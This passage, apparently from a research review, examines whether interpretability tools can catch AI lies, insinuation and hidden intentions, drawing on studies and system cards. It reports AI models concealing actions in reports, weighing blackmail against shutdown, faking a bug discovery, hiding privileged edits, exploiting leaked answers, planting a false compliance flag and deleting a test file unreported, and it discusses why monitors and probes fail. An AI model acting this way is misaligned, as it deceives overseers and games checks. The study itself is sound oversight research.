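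This is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already amounts to detecting a lie. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies they can already detect in some other way. Police would have the same problem if they tested a polygraph only on suspects whose guilt had come to light by other means. The trial would leave out the suspects who had hidden their guilt best, so its results would be little guide to how well the polygraph worked on them. To test a detector of insinuations, an overseer would need to know both what the model believed and what it wanted its hearer to infer.

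Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise a related problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Something can mislead others without planning to. An opossum that plays dead is acting on instinct. A dog may whine at the door when it doesn't need to go out, because whining has got it into the garden before. But a poker player bluffs because of the effect he expects it to have on his opponent's beliefs. Smith and colleagues want detectors for the poker player's kind of deception, and argue that researchers lack examples of it from AI systems that they can label with confidence.

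One case that Smith and colleagues discuss comes close to insinuation. A language model summarised loan applications, and a second copy read the summaries and decided who got a loan. The training data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. The second copy was in effect the friendly hearer and the monitor the hostile one. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model planned any of this, since in such a narrow task it could just as easily have learned a reflex. If it was a reflex, the summaries conveyed the message without any communicative intention, and a detector that found no intention to deceive would be correct.

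Smith and colleagues recommend telling a reflex from a plan by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it. One could, for example, give the model evidence that its reader already knew the applicant's nationality. Telling the two apart is harder with models than with people because it is less clear what models want. An officer knows that a driver wants to avoid a ticket, and can infer from this what he probably meant by his odd question. A model's goals are often as uncertain as its beliefs, so its words could fit many combinations of the two.

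### Playing a part

Actors say false things without lying, and language models readily play roles. Smith and colleagues examined an honesty benchmark that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. Only the agent knows there has been a breach, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, and also described its own rigid posture and adrenaline. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, but it reads more like a short story. When the researchers asked Gemini who would be most likely to write instructions like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

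In another test, the user claimed that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help him build a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose to frustrate him. Labeling the answer by its letter alone would count this as a lie, but nobody who wanted to deceive the user would tell him the answer was deliberately wrong.

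An overseer might prefer a detector that flags falsehoods even when a model is playing a role, since the user gets the same false claim either way. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore define a model's lies by the beliefs of its default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when given no other role. They collected 8,916 answers from three models and ran eight probes from earlier work on them. In half of the answers, the model played one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a loyal Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

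Most of the probes seemed to work on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer came after the ordinary assistant's instructions, and every false one came after instructions to play a character, so a probe could do well just by detecting the character. When the researchers put both true and false answers after the same character's instructions, the AUROC of the Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, which means it tended to score true answers as more likely to be lies than false ones. Some other probes held up. One that was trained on pairs of honest and dishonest answers to the same instructions fell only from 0.906 to 0.901.

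### Probes that learn the wrong thing

Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that many of the probes were detecting obedience. Models are trained both to be honest and to follow instructions, so in ordinary examples the honest answer is usually also the obedient one. The researchers separated the two by asking for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then supplying either the correct answer in round brackets or a wrong answer in square ones. Seven of the eight earlier probes did worse than chance on these questions, with AUROCs as low as 0.032. The eighth did well, but it seemed to measure in the wrong direction throughout.

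A probe that detects obedience instead of lying would be seriously flawed as a detector of corporate misconduct. If a company told its pricing model to hint to competitors that prices should rise, the model would be following instructions, so the probe would score its messages as honest. The researchers trained their own probe on examples in which the instructions called for a wrong answer. It scored 0.976 when true and false answers followed the same character's instructions, but they expect other misleading patterns to remain. On one of the other models, the Did-You-Lie probe passed all three of their tests for misleading patterns but scored only 0.171 on the characters.

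*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show how a probe can learn the wrong thing even when its training examples contain no errors. The instructions tell a model whether a flag is set to 0 or 1. Someone who says he is an ally or a rival then asks for the setting, and the model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict the setting, using only conversations with allies. In these conversations, the true setting always matches the answer the model should give, so the probe could be detecting either. With rivals the two are always opposite, so a probe that has learned the expected answer will get every rival conversation wrong.

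Jayabahu trained a model to deceive rivals, and it did so every time. A probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A researcher who saw only this number might have concluded that the model was hiding the truth or no longer represented it. But a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and it may have been picking up a copy of the instructions, which stated the setting outright. The result shows that a low score doesn't necessarily mean the truth is hidden or missing, but it doesn't show that such probes would work on realistic lies.

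An overseer who trained a probe to find a model's intended message could run into the same problem. She would have many conversations in which the model had spoken plainly, and few or none in which she knew it had been hinting. In plain speech, the literal content and the intended message are usually the same, so the probe might learn the literal content instead. It would then go wrong in the conversations where the two differ.

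### Concealment and equivocation

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to train separate probes for different ways of misleading. They gave nine recent models simulated errands in applications such as email, shopping and music, under pressures such as a notice from an authority or a broken tool. A language model judge compared what each model reported to the user with what that model had done. The judge distinguished falsification (a false claim that the record contradicts), concealment (leaving out a material fact the model already knew) and equivocation (evasive or downplaying language about a known problem).

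One model falsified its report by saying it had deleted a set of emails when it had deleted none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the songs a user had asked for, stopped trying to remove others after a notice threatened its future eligibility, and reported only the additions, which is concealment. The judge found misleading reports in up to a quarter of a model's runs, but none in Claude Opus 5's. Among the 414 misleading runs where the judge's repeated votes agreed on the type, 343 were falsification, 69 concealment and 2 equivocation. Either these models rarely equivocate, or the judge rarely recognises it.

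The probes were trained on the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as the transcripts were replayed through it. The table shows the share of misleading runs that the probes caught in real transcripts from Google's Gemini, at three false positive rates.

| Probe | Misleading runs in the test | AUROC | Caught at 1% | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification only | 37 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
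| All three probes together | 39 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe missed four out of five cases at the strictest setting, despite an AUROC of 0.979. The false positive rate is also measured per turn, while the share caught is measured per run, and runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would mean that about 15% of honest runs set off at least one alarm, and a 2% rate about 28%.

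The figures provide almost no evidence about concealment or equivocation, because 37 of the 39 misleading runs were falsification and Zhang and colleagues do not report separate scores for the other two probes. Adding those probes reduced the share of cases caught at every setting, perhaps because three probes together give more false alarms than one and so need stricter thresholds.

Using a second model also creates a problem. GLM-4.7-Flash processes the transcript much as an attentive reader would, and its activations depend on what is in the transcript. If an innocent model and a scheming one had produced exactly the same transcript, the probe would have given both the same score. Like the police officer with Bassa, the overseer may be well placed to judge what the words suggest, but she has not inspected the speaker.

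Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found that probes trained on one collection of lies do badly on others. They ran six kinds of probe on four sets of lies, which included a model claiming to be human and a model denying that it knew the user's gender. The average AUROCs were between 0.41 and 0.48, no better than guessing. But probes trained on part of each test set averaged 0.93 on the rest of it. So each kind of lie left a pattern in the activations that the other probes had not learned to detect.

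A general detector of insinuation would need a pattern common to all insinuations, and there may not be one. Smith and colleagues make this point about deception using the example of a chess program. The program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, even though no part of it represents that idea and each move comes from a separate search.

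### The speaker who believes his own story

A speaker can also talk himself into an innocent account of what he is doing. A driver might persuade himself, for example, that he is only trying to save everyone some paperwork. He still picks words that a corrupt officer will understand as an offer, and he would be disappointed if she took them at face value. If an honest officer accuses him of offering a bribe, he sincerely denies it. A perfect lie detector would correctly find that he is not lying.

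The same could be true of a pricing model that had come to see its messages to competitors as harmless remarks about the market. It would sincerely deny having proposed anything. An overseer relying on a lie detector would conclude that there had been no proposal, though the result would show only that the model believed what it said. A very accurate detector could make this mistake more likely, since she would have more reason to trust it.

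Smith and colleagues give some evidence that a model's beliefs about itself can shift in this way. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it maintained this so firmly in conversation that they think its belief may have changed. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that researchers can't assume a model believes in one context what it said in another, and that a statement that looks like a lie may be honest.

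Von Klinski and colleagues' definition partly solves this problem. It counts a model as lying when it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even if the model temporarily believes its own statement. The overseer can find out what the default assistant would say about a question such as whether the Moon landing was real by asking it several times in a neutral setting. But she can't use this method to find out what the pricing model meant by a particular message, because the default assistant never sent that message and has no belief of its own about its purpose.

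Checking the model's beliefs at the moment it wrote the message would not help much either, since it might already have accepted the innocent account by then. The self-deceived driver believes that he is saving paperwork, but he still chooses his words so that a corrupt officer will take them as an offer. To refute his denial, an overseer would need evidence of that aim, which a reading of his beliefs would not give her.

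## Reading intentions: what the tools have found in language models

An overseer looking for a speaker's aim has to distinguish it from everything else on the speaker's mind. The table lists four ways a model that sets prices could have price fixing in mind. Only in the bottom row would it be false for the model to deny having proposed price fixing.

| What the model has in mind | Example | What it does if the competitor doesn't react |
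|---|---|---|
| A topic | Its instructions forbid price fixing, so it takes care not to discuss prices | Nothing |
| A side effect it foresees | It announces a price rise to customers, and expects the competitor to see the notice and follow | Nothing, because the customers have their notice |
| An interpretation others might make | It tells the competitor that it has been a hard year for everybody, knowing that a regulator could take this for an invitation | Nothing, because it was only being friendly |
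| A communicative intention | It writes that everybody would be better off if this price war ended, so that the competitor will realise it is proposing a truce | It hints again, more clearly |

The right-hand column gives a rough test of intention. A speaker who wants an effect will usually try again if it doesn't happen, while one who only foresees the effect has no reason to. The test can miss an intention, since a speaker who fears getting caught may hint once and give up.

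To know what the model meant, an overseer would have to find the message, show that the model chose its words to convey it, and show that the model intended the competitor to recognise that purpose.

### How activations become words

Researchers have several tools that turn a model's activations into words. One is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to break activations down into simpler patterns, called features. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the network approximates it as a sum:

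h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, and each a measures how strongly that pattern is present at the moment. Training pushes most of the a's to zero, so only a few features describe any one piece of text. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the passages where it is strongest and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that performs well on some data may fail on other data.

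The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a public report on the model's abilities and risks, describes how Anthropic used features to monitor the model's training. Anthropic chose features for concepts such as deception and flagged any transcript in which one of them was stronger than in 99% of a reference set. It then had to discard groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. These false alarms belong in the top row of the table.

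An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the models they wanted to inspect. They run the original model on some text and save its activations. They then give the oracle a prompt that contains a row of placeholder symbols and a question. Early in the oracle's own calculation, they add a saved activation v to the oracle's activation h at each placeholder:

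h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|

Here |h| and |v| are the overall sizes of the two lists, so the saved activation contributes its direction but not its size. The oracle then finishes its calculation and writes an answer. It learned to do this from about a million examples, in which it answered questions about the instructions a model had received, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or guessed the words before or after the saved activations. None of these tasks required it to distinguish a speaker's intention from the impression the words gave.

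Anthropic now reserves the name activation verbalizer for a tool that is trained differently. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. The pair scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original, so the verbalizer has to put useful information into its text. Training was unstable when both models started as exact copies of the model under inspection, so the researchers first trained them on summaries, written by Claude, of the text that preceded each activation.

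This score rewards descriptions that pick out the right activation, but a description can do that without being true. Neighbours can direct a visitor to "the haunted house" even if it has no ghost. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) finds that such explanations can be incomplete or inaccurate and offers a training method to reduce the errors. Anthropic warns that its verbalizer may invent details. Anthropic treats a concept as well supported if the verbalizer mentions it consistently, especially at several points in the text, but even then claims only that the model represents the concept.

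A verbalizer might also reconstruct the text the model was processing and base its explanation on that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to methods that put activations into words. It is especially serious for hints, because the explanation would then rest only on the speaker's words, as the police officer's judgment does.

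The Jacobian lens does without a second model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind the soccer and rugby experiment, ask which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the activations there would change the activations at the final layer, from which the model picks its words. A table of such effects is a Jacobian. They average it over many texts:

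J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

In this formula, h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the list at the final layer and position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. The average covers such pairs of positions in 1,000 sample texts. Averaging separates a general readiness to say a word from whatever use one particular text makes of it. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and pass the result through the model's own last step:

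lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W_U is the table of weights the model uses to score every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Sorting the tokens by these numbers gives a ranked list of words.

The list has no grammar, so it cannot distinguish a driver who plans to offer the officer money from one who fears the officer will think so. The lens also reads only single tokens, but *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to score longer candidate phrases, so an overseer could compare "offer a bribe" and "pay the fine". The overseer still could not tell from a phrase whether the speaker wanted, expected or feared what it described.

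The lens may miss some strategic thinking. The patterns it captures account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect that a model could misbehave in well-practised ways without them. For example, a pricing model that had hinted at collusion thousands of times might no longer need to represent the plan in a form that the lens could detect.

### Reading what a hint is about

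Researchers can use the guessing game Taboo to test whether these tools can read the message behind a hint. They train a model to help the user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The model's hints are indirect speech, and the researchers already know the intended message.

Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads internal states. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) took activations from another model while it was composing a hint, and their oracle named the word 93% of the time. The oracle could have guessed many of these words from the hint itself, as a human player would. But it also did well when they had the model write uninformative text instead, so it cannot have relied entirely on the text.

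Verbalizers can also recover secret words, though not at every position in a text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that verbalizers named the word at only 14% to 27% of positions when applied to retrained copies of the models they were trained on, so an overseer who checked a single position and found nothing would have learned little. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, recovered most of the secret words by describing the difference between a retrained model's activations and the original's.

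These results show that a tool can sometimes read what a hint is about, but not that it can read an insinuation. The player knows that there is a secret word and that the model wants him to guess it, so the model has nothing to deny. Bersia and Gaintseva also found that training left a trace of the word in the model's activations even when the conversation was about something else. A pricing model might similarly carry a trace of collusion into every conversation, so finding the trace would not prove that collusion was behind a particular remark.

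*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on the same game, and they named the word correctly in 17% to 65% of attempts. The oracles also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, but these ratings did not predict whether an answer was right, so they could not be used to tell which answers to trust. One oracle claimed 100% confidence in both a correct answer and a wrong one, and on average it rated its wrong answers higher than its right ones.

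Two other methods worked better. Torrielli and colleagues asked an oracle the same question twenty times and took the share of the most common answer as its confidence. In the example with the two claims of 100%, this gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one. They also gave the oracles the list of 20 possible words and compared the probability of each word. This made every oracle more accurate and more than doubled the accuracy of at least one.

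An overseer could copy the method with the list by asking an oracle to choose between two descriptions of the driver's question, as an offer or as an honest enquiry. But the oracle would have to choose one even if the driver had meant something the overseer hadn't thought of. She would also have no way to check the oracle's confidence. Torrielli and colleagues could check theirs because they knew the secret words, but nobody has a collection of real hints labelled with the speakers' intentions.

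Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on the model under suspicion can make it worse at revealing what that model hides. In the clearest comparison, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding the same word. The word was still detectable inside these last oracles, but they had learned not to report it. A possible reason is that a concept present in every training example doesn't help the oracle tell examples apart. If so, an oracle trained on a model that constantly represented collusion might learn not to report collusion.

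### Thinking about blackmail without attempting it

One of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments shows that a model can represent a concept without planning to act on it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional job with access to a company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut the model down that day. As the model read about the affair, the lens listed "leverage", "scandal" and the beginning of "blackmail". Just before the model's turn to respond, it listed "threatening" and "murder". But in 180 runs across six versions of the story, the model never attempted blackmail.

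The lens had also listed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested the model recognised the story as a test. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, or 7%. In most of the others it still refused on ethical grounds. The words about blackmail were present before many refusals and a few attempts, so an overseer who treated them as evidence of a plan would have been wrong nearly every time.

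Words about concealment can be just as misleading. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 received a wrong result from a software tool and replaced it with the correct value without telling the user. The lens had listed "hiding" before the result came back, which Gurnee and colleagues attribute to the model's instructions, which described its use of tools as private. The word "secret" appeared immediately after the wrong result, and that timing fits better with a decision to conceal the change. But the instructions could also explain "secret", because they had already introduced the idea of secrecy.

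A reading is stronger evidence of intention when the model then acts in a way that fits it. Opus 4.6 failed to find a flaw in a piece of software, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. This is better evidence than "leverage" in the blackmail test, because here the model went on to do what the word suggested.

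Anthropic's experiments with Claude Mythos Preview show that strengthening a feature can suppress the behaviour it is named for. In one session, an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for passwords it had no authority to use. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. When the researchers weakened the feature, the model used ordinary means instead. When they strengthened it, the model also stopped searching, and often refused the task as unsafe. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misbehaviour more likely. A strong reading of this feature could therefore come from a model about to misbehave or from one about to refuse.

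Training can also give a model a lasting association with a concept, whatever the task. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model organism that its developers had trained to exploit the biases of an automatic grader and to hide this aim. The lens listed "reward" and "bias" even when the user asked the model to multiply 17 by 23. Because these words appeared when there was nothing to exploit, they can help show that something is wrong with the model, but not what it meant by any one answer.

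Readings can also support an innocent explanation. In a test of Claude Opus 4.5, an auditor returned invented search results claiming that Anthropic had shut down one of its research teams. The model ignored them and reported other news that it had made up. While the model was processing the results, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently taken them for an attempt to manipulate it. The reading makes it less likely that the model was suppressing bad news about its developer, but does not excuse the invented news.

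### Three cases from Claude Mythos Preview

The Mythos Preview system card contains unusually detailed readings of models that had done something wrong and had an innocent explanation available. In one case, a model needed to edit files it didn't have permission to edit. It added code to a configuration file, where the code would run with greater privileges than the model had, and made the code remove itself afterwards. A comment in the code explained that this would keep later comparisons of the file clean. Programmers do clean up for this reason, and Anthropic accepts that the explanation is technically plausible. But as the model ran the cleanup commands, features relating to strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

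The comment was not necessarily a lie, because removing the inserted code both kept the comparison clean and hid the change. The model may have intended the concealment or only foreseen it. One could test this by telling the model that a separate log had already recorded the change. Cleaning up would then no longer hide anything, but a model that aimed only to tidy the file would still do it. Anthropic reports neither an experiment of this kind nor one that suppresses the manipulation features to see whether the model would still clean up.

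Other evidence also counts against the innocent explanation. The model had called its method "sneaky", and while the model was still composing the plan, the verbalizer predicted that a malicious setting would come next. This makes it hard to believe that the model regarded the whole operation as routine. The same evidence is weaker on the purpose of the cleanup, the only part that the comment explained.

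In another case, the model was instructed to estimate a number without reading certain database records, which contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran an overly broad search, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the leaked figure without disclosing this, and gave a wider confidence interval (a range in which the true value probably lies) than it needed to. An innocent researcher who was unsure of her estimate would also give a fairly wide range. At this point, features relating to avoiding suspicion were active, and the verbalizer described the model as responding strategically "while maintaining plausible deniability".

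The phrase is striking, but the wording is the verbalizer's and may not match how the model represented the matter. The model had also written in its reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anyone reading that would suspect a cover-up, and the verbalizer might have inferred one too if it had recovered the text from the model's internal state. The reading therefore adds little to what the written reasoning already revealed. Anthropic reports no test of whether the state the verbalizer described caused the model to widen the range.

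The readings also supported part of the model's defence. No worrying features were active when it ran the broad search, so Anthropic concluded that it had found the answer by accident. This is reasonable but not certain, because a sparse autoencoder may lack a feature for what the model was thinking. The model may have been telling the truth when it later said it had not meant to see the answer. Features for rationalising theft and for "just following orders" were active as it said this, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model saw its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But someone can use a true excuse to distract from what they did afterwards, and the accident did not explain why the model kept quiet or widened the range.

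In the remaining case, the model had instructions to complete a task without macros, which are small programs that automate steps in a document. It used macros anyway and set a variable called No_macro_used to "True" at the top of its script. Nothing in the script used the variable. The innocent explanation is carelessness, since a programmer may write down a requirement and forget to remove it after changing her approach. The verbalizer described the variable as a trick and as a "compliance marker" meant as a signal to potential checkers. It also produced guesses about what an automatic grader would look for, although the model had written nothing about a grader.

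Because of this silence, the reading adds more here than it did in the case of the leaked answer. But anyone who saw a script full of macros with a statement that it had none would also suspect a trick, and the verbalizer, a retrained version of the same model, is a capable reader. To test whether the verbalizer was reporting the model's intention or its understanding of the script, researchers could give the script to the model as someone else's work and apply the verbalizer again. If the verbalizer still mentioned a trick, its original report could have described how the model understood the script instead of why the model wrote it. Anthropic reports no such comparison and acknowledges that it did not test whether the thoughts about a grader affected what the model wrote.

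None of these acts is an insinuation, because the model was trying to hide what it was doing. The false marker, for instance, resembles the driver's fake tears. These acts are closer to what the driver does after an honest officer objects, when he needs an innocent explanation for his words. A reading that exposes such an explanation as false can help to show that the speaker has something to hide, but an overseer would need further evidence that the speaker had earlier tried to convey an offer.

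### When the tools disagree

Anthropic also used two tools to check whether Mythos Preview privately believed that it was being tested. It applied the verbalizer at the start of each of the model's turns in its safety tests. It built a probe by comparing the model's activations on prompts that called a situation a test with those on prompts that described the same situation without calling it one. The probe was somewhat noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Anthropic was more confident when both tools flagged the same transcript, but when they disagreed, it had no independent way of knowing which was right.

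The verbalizer and the features gave different results in another case from the system card. The model had instructions to fix five failing software tests without modifying any test files. Its solution broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is not the same as modifying one. It then truthfully reported that the five tests passed but left out the deletion. The verbalizer's output mentioned a grader at about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no feature for thoughts about a grader. They trusted the verbalizer and suspected that their sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. They may be right, but the model had been told in its instructions that most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept can bring it to a model's mind almost as strongly as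 an instruction to think about it. So the model may have had grading in mind but deleted the file for some reason other than impressing a grader.

To judge the tools, researchers need cases where they know the model's state for certain. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to create some. They trained a model to put a section sign in its answer whenever it believed that it was being tested, and not to mention this belief in its reasoning. The sign appeared in over 99% of its answers to one set of exam questions, and in at most 0.9% of its answers to any set when they told it that it was not being tested. They then checked whether readings from several tools, applied to activations from before the sign appeared, predicted it.

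The tools did poorly. At the point in the text where they worked best, the strongest of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 (guessing gives 0.5) over four sets of prompts. The best of 22 ways of using the Jacobian lens reached 0.717, and the best of the activation oracle's readings reached 0.632. Even these scores may be too high, because the researchers picked the best of many methods. A probe from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 and three others built in a similar way had medians between 0.45 and 0.56.

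The section sign may not be a perfect label. It tended to appear on prompts that the model had openly recognised as test questions before the special training, but not on those where it had suspected that its behaviour was being tested. Some of the apparent errors could therefore be cases where the model thought it was being tested but did not produce the sign. Donnelly and colleagues also used only one model and did not try a verbalizer like Anthropic's.

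One of their results shows that a detector can pass a causal test, in which an overseer intervenes on the state it reads, and still be a bad detector. When they added the pattern one probe relied on to the model's activations, the share of answers with the section sign rose from 5% to about 41% on a set of harmful requests. Pushing in the opposite direction reduced it to 0.2%. The pattern clearly influenced the behaviour, yet the same probe was no better than guessing at predicting when the sign would appear, with a median AUROC of 0.485. Perhaps the probe failed because the model also uses other patterns to represent the same belief.

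A model's belief about whether it is being tested should be easier to read than its communicative intentions. The question has a yes-or-no answer, and researchers can write any number of prompts in which the model is or isn't being tested. It is much harder to write prompts that control what a model wants its hearer to recognise.

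## What an overseer would have to establish

Suppose a pricing model has told a competitor that everybody would be better off if this price war ended. It denies having proposed a truce, but a reading of its internal states suggests that it did. To reject the denial because of the reading, an overseer would have to establish six things:

1. The reading measures what its label claims.
2. The state it found is the model's own aim, not a topic it was considering or part of a role it was playing.
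3. That state helped cause the model's choice of words.
4. The content of the state matches the message she accuses the model of conveying.
5. She knows how often the tool is wrong about speakers of this kind.
6. Somebody independent of her can repeat the reading and get the same result.

If any of the first four is false, the model's denial may be true. Even when the reading is correct, the overseer needs error rates and repetition to know that it is correct and to prove it to anybody else.

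### What the label means and whose aim it is

The overseer can test a label such as "secrecy" on new cases that separate the property from the vocabulary that usually goes with it. For the pricing model, she needs messages that mention price fixing without proposing it, such as a refusal to discuss prices, and proposals that never use the word "price".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a case where a feature's label is open to doubt. Because of a bug, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. While it was considering this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic concludes that the model represented ignoring an implied restriction as morally wrong. But the feature might also respond to any awkward workaround, and one transcript isn't enough to tell. It would help to check whether the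 feature stayed inactive on a task where emptying files was the normal procedure.

The test cases may be mislabeled. Earlier researchers had counted a model's answers as lies when it got science questions wrong after the user mentioned a harmful purpose. When Cooney and colleagues re-examined a set of these answers, another model disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the supposed lies, so some of them may have been correct. A detector that scored well on such a set might not be detecting lies.

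Even a correct label for a model's internal state may describe a role the model is playing rather than the model itself. In a common test, a model plays a trading bot called Alpha, which can trade on an illegal tip and then has to report to its boss. Smith and colleagues ask whether a model that hides the tip is itself deceiving anyone or only playing a bot that does. An overseer could check by telling the model that it can stop role-playing and asking it about itself. When Smith and colleagues did this with Gemini, it almost always dropped the characters from the honesty benchmark, but not its Qwen identity. Internal states may offer another check, since *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that they marked Claude's responses as fictional when it played a character other than itself.

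Playing a role excuses the pricing model less than it excuses an actor. If the company told the model to play a ruthless negotiator and it used the role to propose a truce to a real competitor, the proposal was real. The excuse would help only if the model believed the competitor was part of the fiction.

Changing the situation can show whether a model is pursuing an aim or only mentioning a topic, just as it can show whether the model is following a plan or a reflex. If the competitor had already announced a price increase, a model that wanted a truce would have less reason to hint at one, while a model that was just making conversation might still say the same thing.

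In another early version of Mythos Preview, the topic of the model's internal states could easily have been mistaken for its aim. After a safety filter stopped it from putting a risky setting into a script, the model left the setting out and wrote a comment telling the user to add it later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active while it wrote the comment, but the activation verbalizer described the model as thinking it was right to leave the decision to the user. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking that the model was getting around a check, not as showing that it thought this was wrong. An overseer who had seen only the features might have accused it of trying to hide something.

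### Whether the state shaped the words, and what it contained

The overseer can test whether the suspect state caused the message by restarting the model from just before it wrote the message, weakening that state, and having the model write the message again many times. Anthropic used this approach to study destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. It cut transcripts off just before the action and generated new continuations while strengthening or weakening particular internal patterns. If the pricing model hinted at a truce in 80 of 100 ordinary continuations and in 10 of 100 with the suspect state weakened, the state probably helped cause the hint. She should also alter an unrelated pattern by the same amount, because any large disturbance can change the wording.

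This test can mislead the overseer because a state may cause an action without being the intention behind it. When Anthropic strengthened patterns for feeling peaceful or relaxed, the model deliberated less and took destructive actions more often. Calmness helped cause these actions, but the model did not delete files in order to be calm. The test's result may also not carry over to a later version, since Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during training.

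The overseer therefore has to check the content as well. For the pricing model, that content would have to include both the truce and the aim of getting the competitor to recognise the proposal. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the words "secretly" and "trick" turned up inside a model trained to write malicious code. These words fit the model's known flaw, but they don't identify the trick or its victim.

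As a safeguard, the overseer can write down the alleged message and several innocent alternatives before looking at the reading, then ask people who don't know which is which to match the reading to one of them. If they can't pick out the alleged message, the overseer probably supplied it herself. If they can, they should also see a reading of the model processing the same remark as someone else's, in case the tool inferred the message from the words alone.

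### Error rates and independent checks

An average error rate is of little use if it was measured on a different kind of speaker. The overseer needs trials that use the same model or a closely related one, in similar conversations, and that include innocent remarks that sound like hints. Smith and colleagues warn that an evaluation that works for one model may fail for another. They also point out that if evaluators label the trial cases using a model's written reasoning, a detector that passes may recognise only deception that the model has spelled out.

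Cooney and colleagues suggest a contest to produce better trials. One team builds models that lie, and another tries to catch them without flagging too many honest ones. The contest would be informative only if the first team put as much pressure on its models to hide their lies as real training might at its strongest, but such teams have far less computing power than the companies that build the largest models. A capable model might also recognise the contest and lie more clumsily than it would elsewhere. Cooney and colleagues did not train any models against their detectors, so their results do not show how well the detectors would work on models trained to evade them.

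Independent checking should be easier with a model than with a person, because an outsider with the model, the transcript and the tool could rerun the calculation without knowing the first result. But this requires access. Anyone can look up Jacobian lens readings for some open models on a public website. Anthropic, however, decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, and it studied early versions that even its partners may never have used. To allow independent checks of such a model, the company would have to give an outside inspector access and let her choose which transcripts to check.

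### How much a positive reading proves

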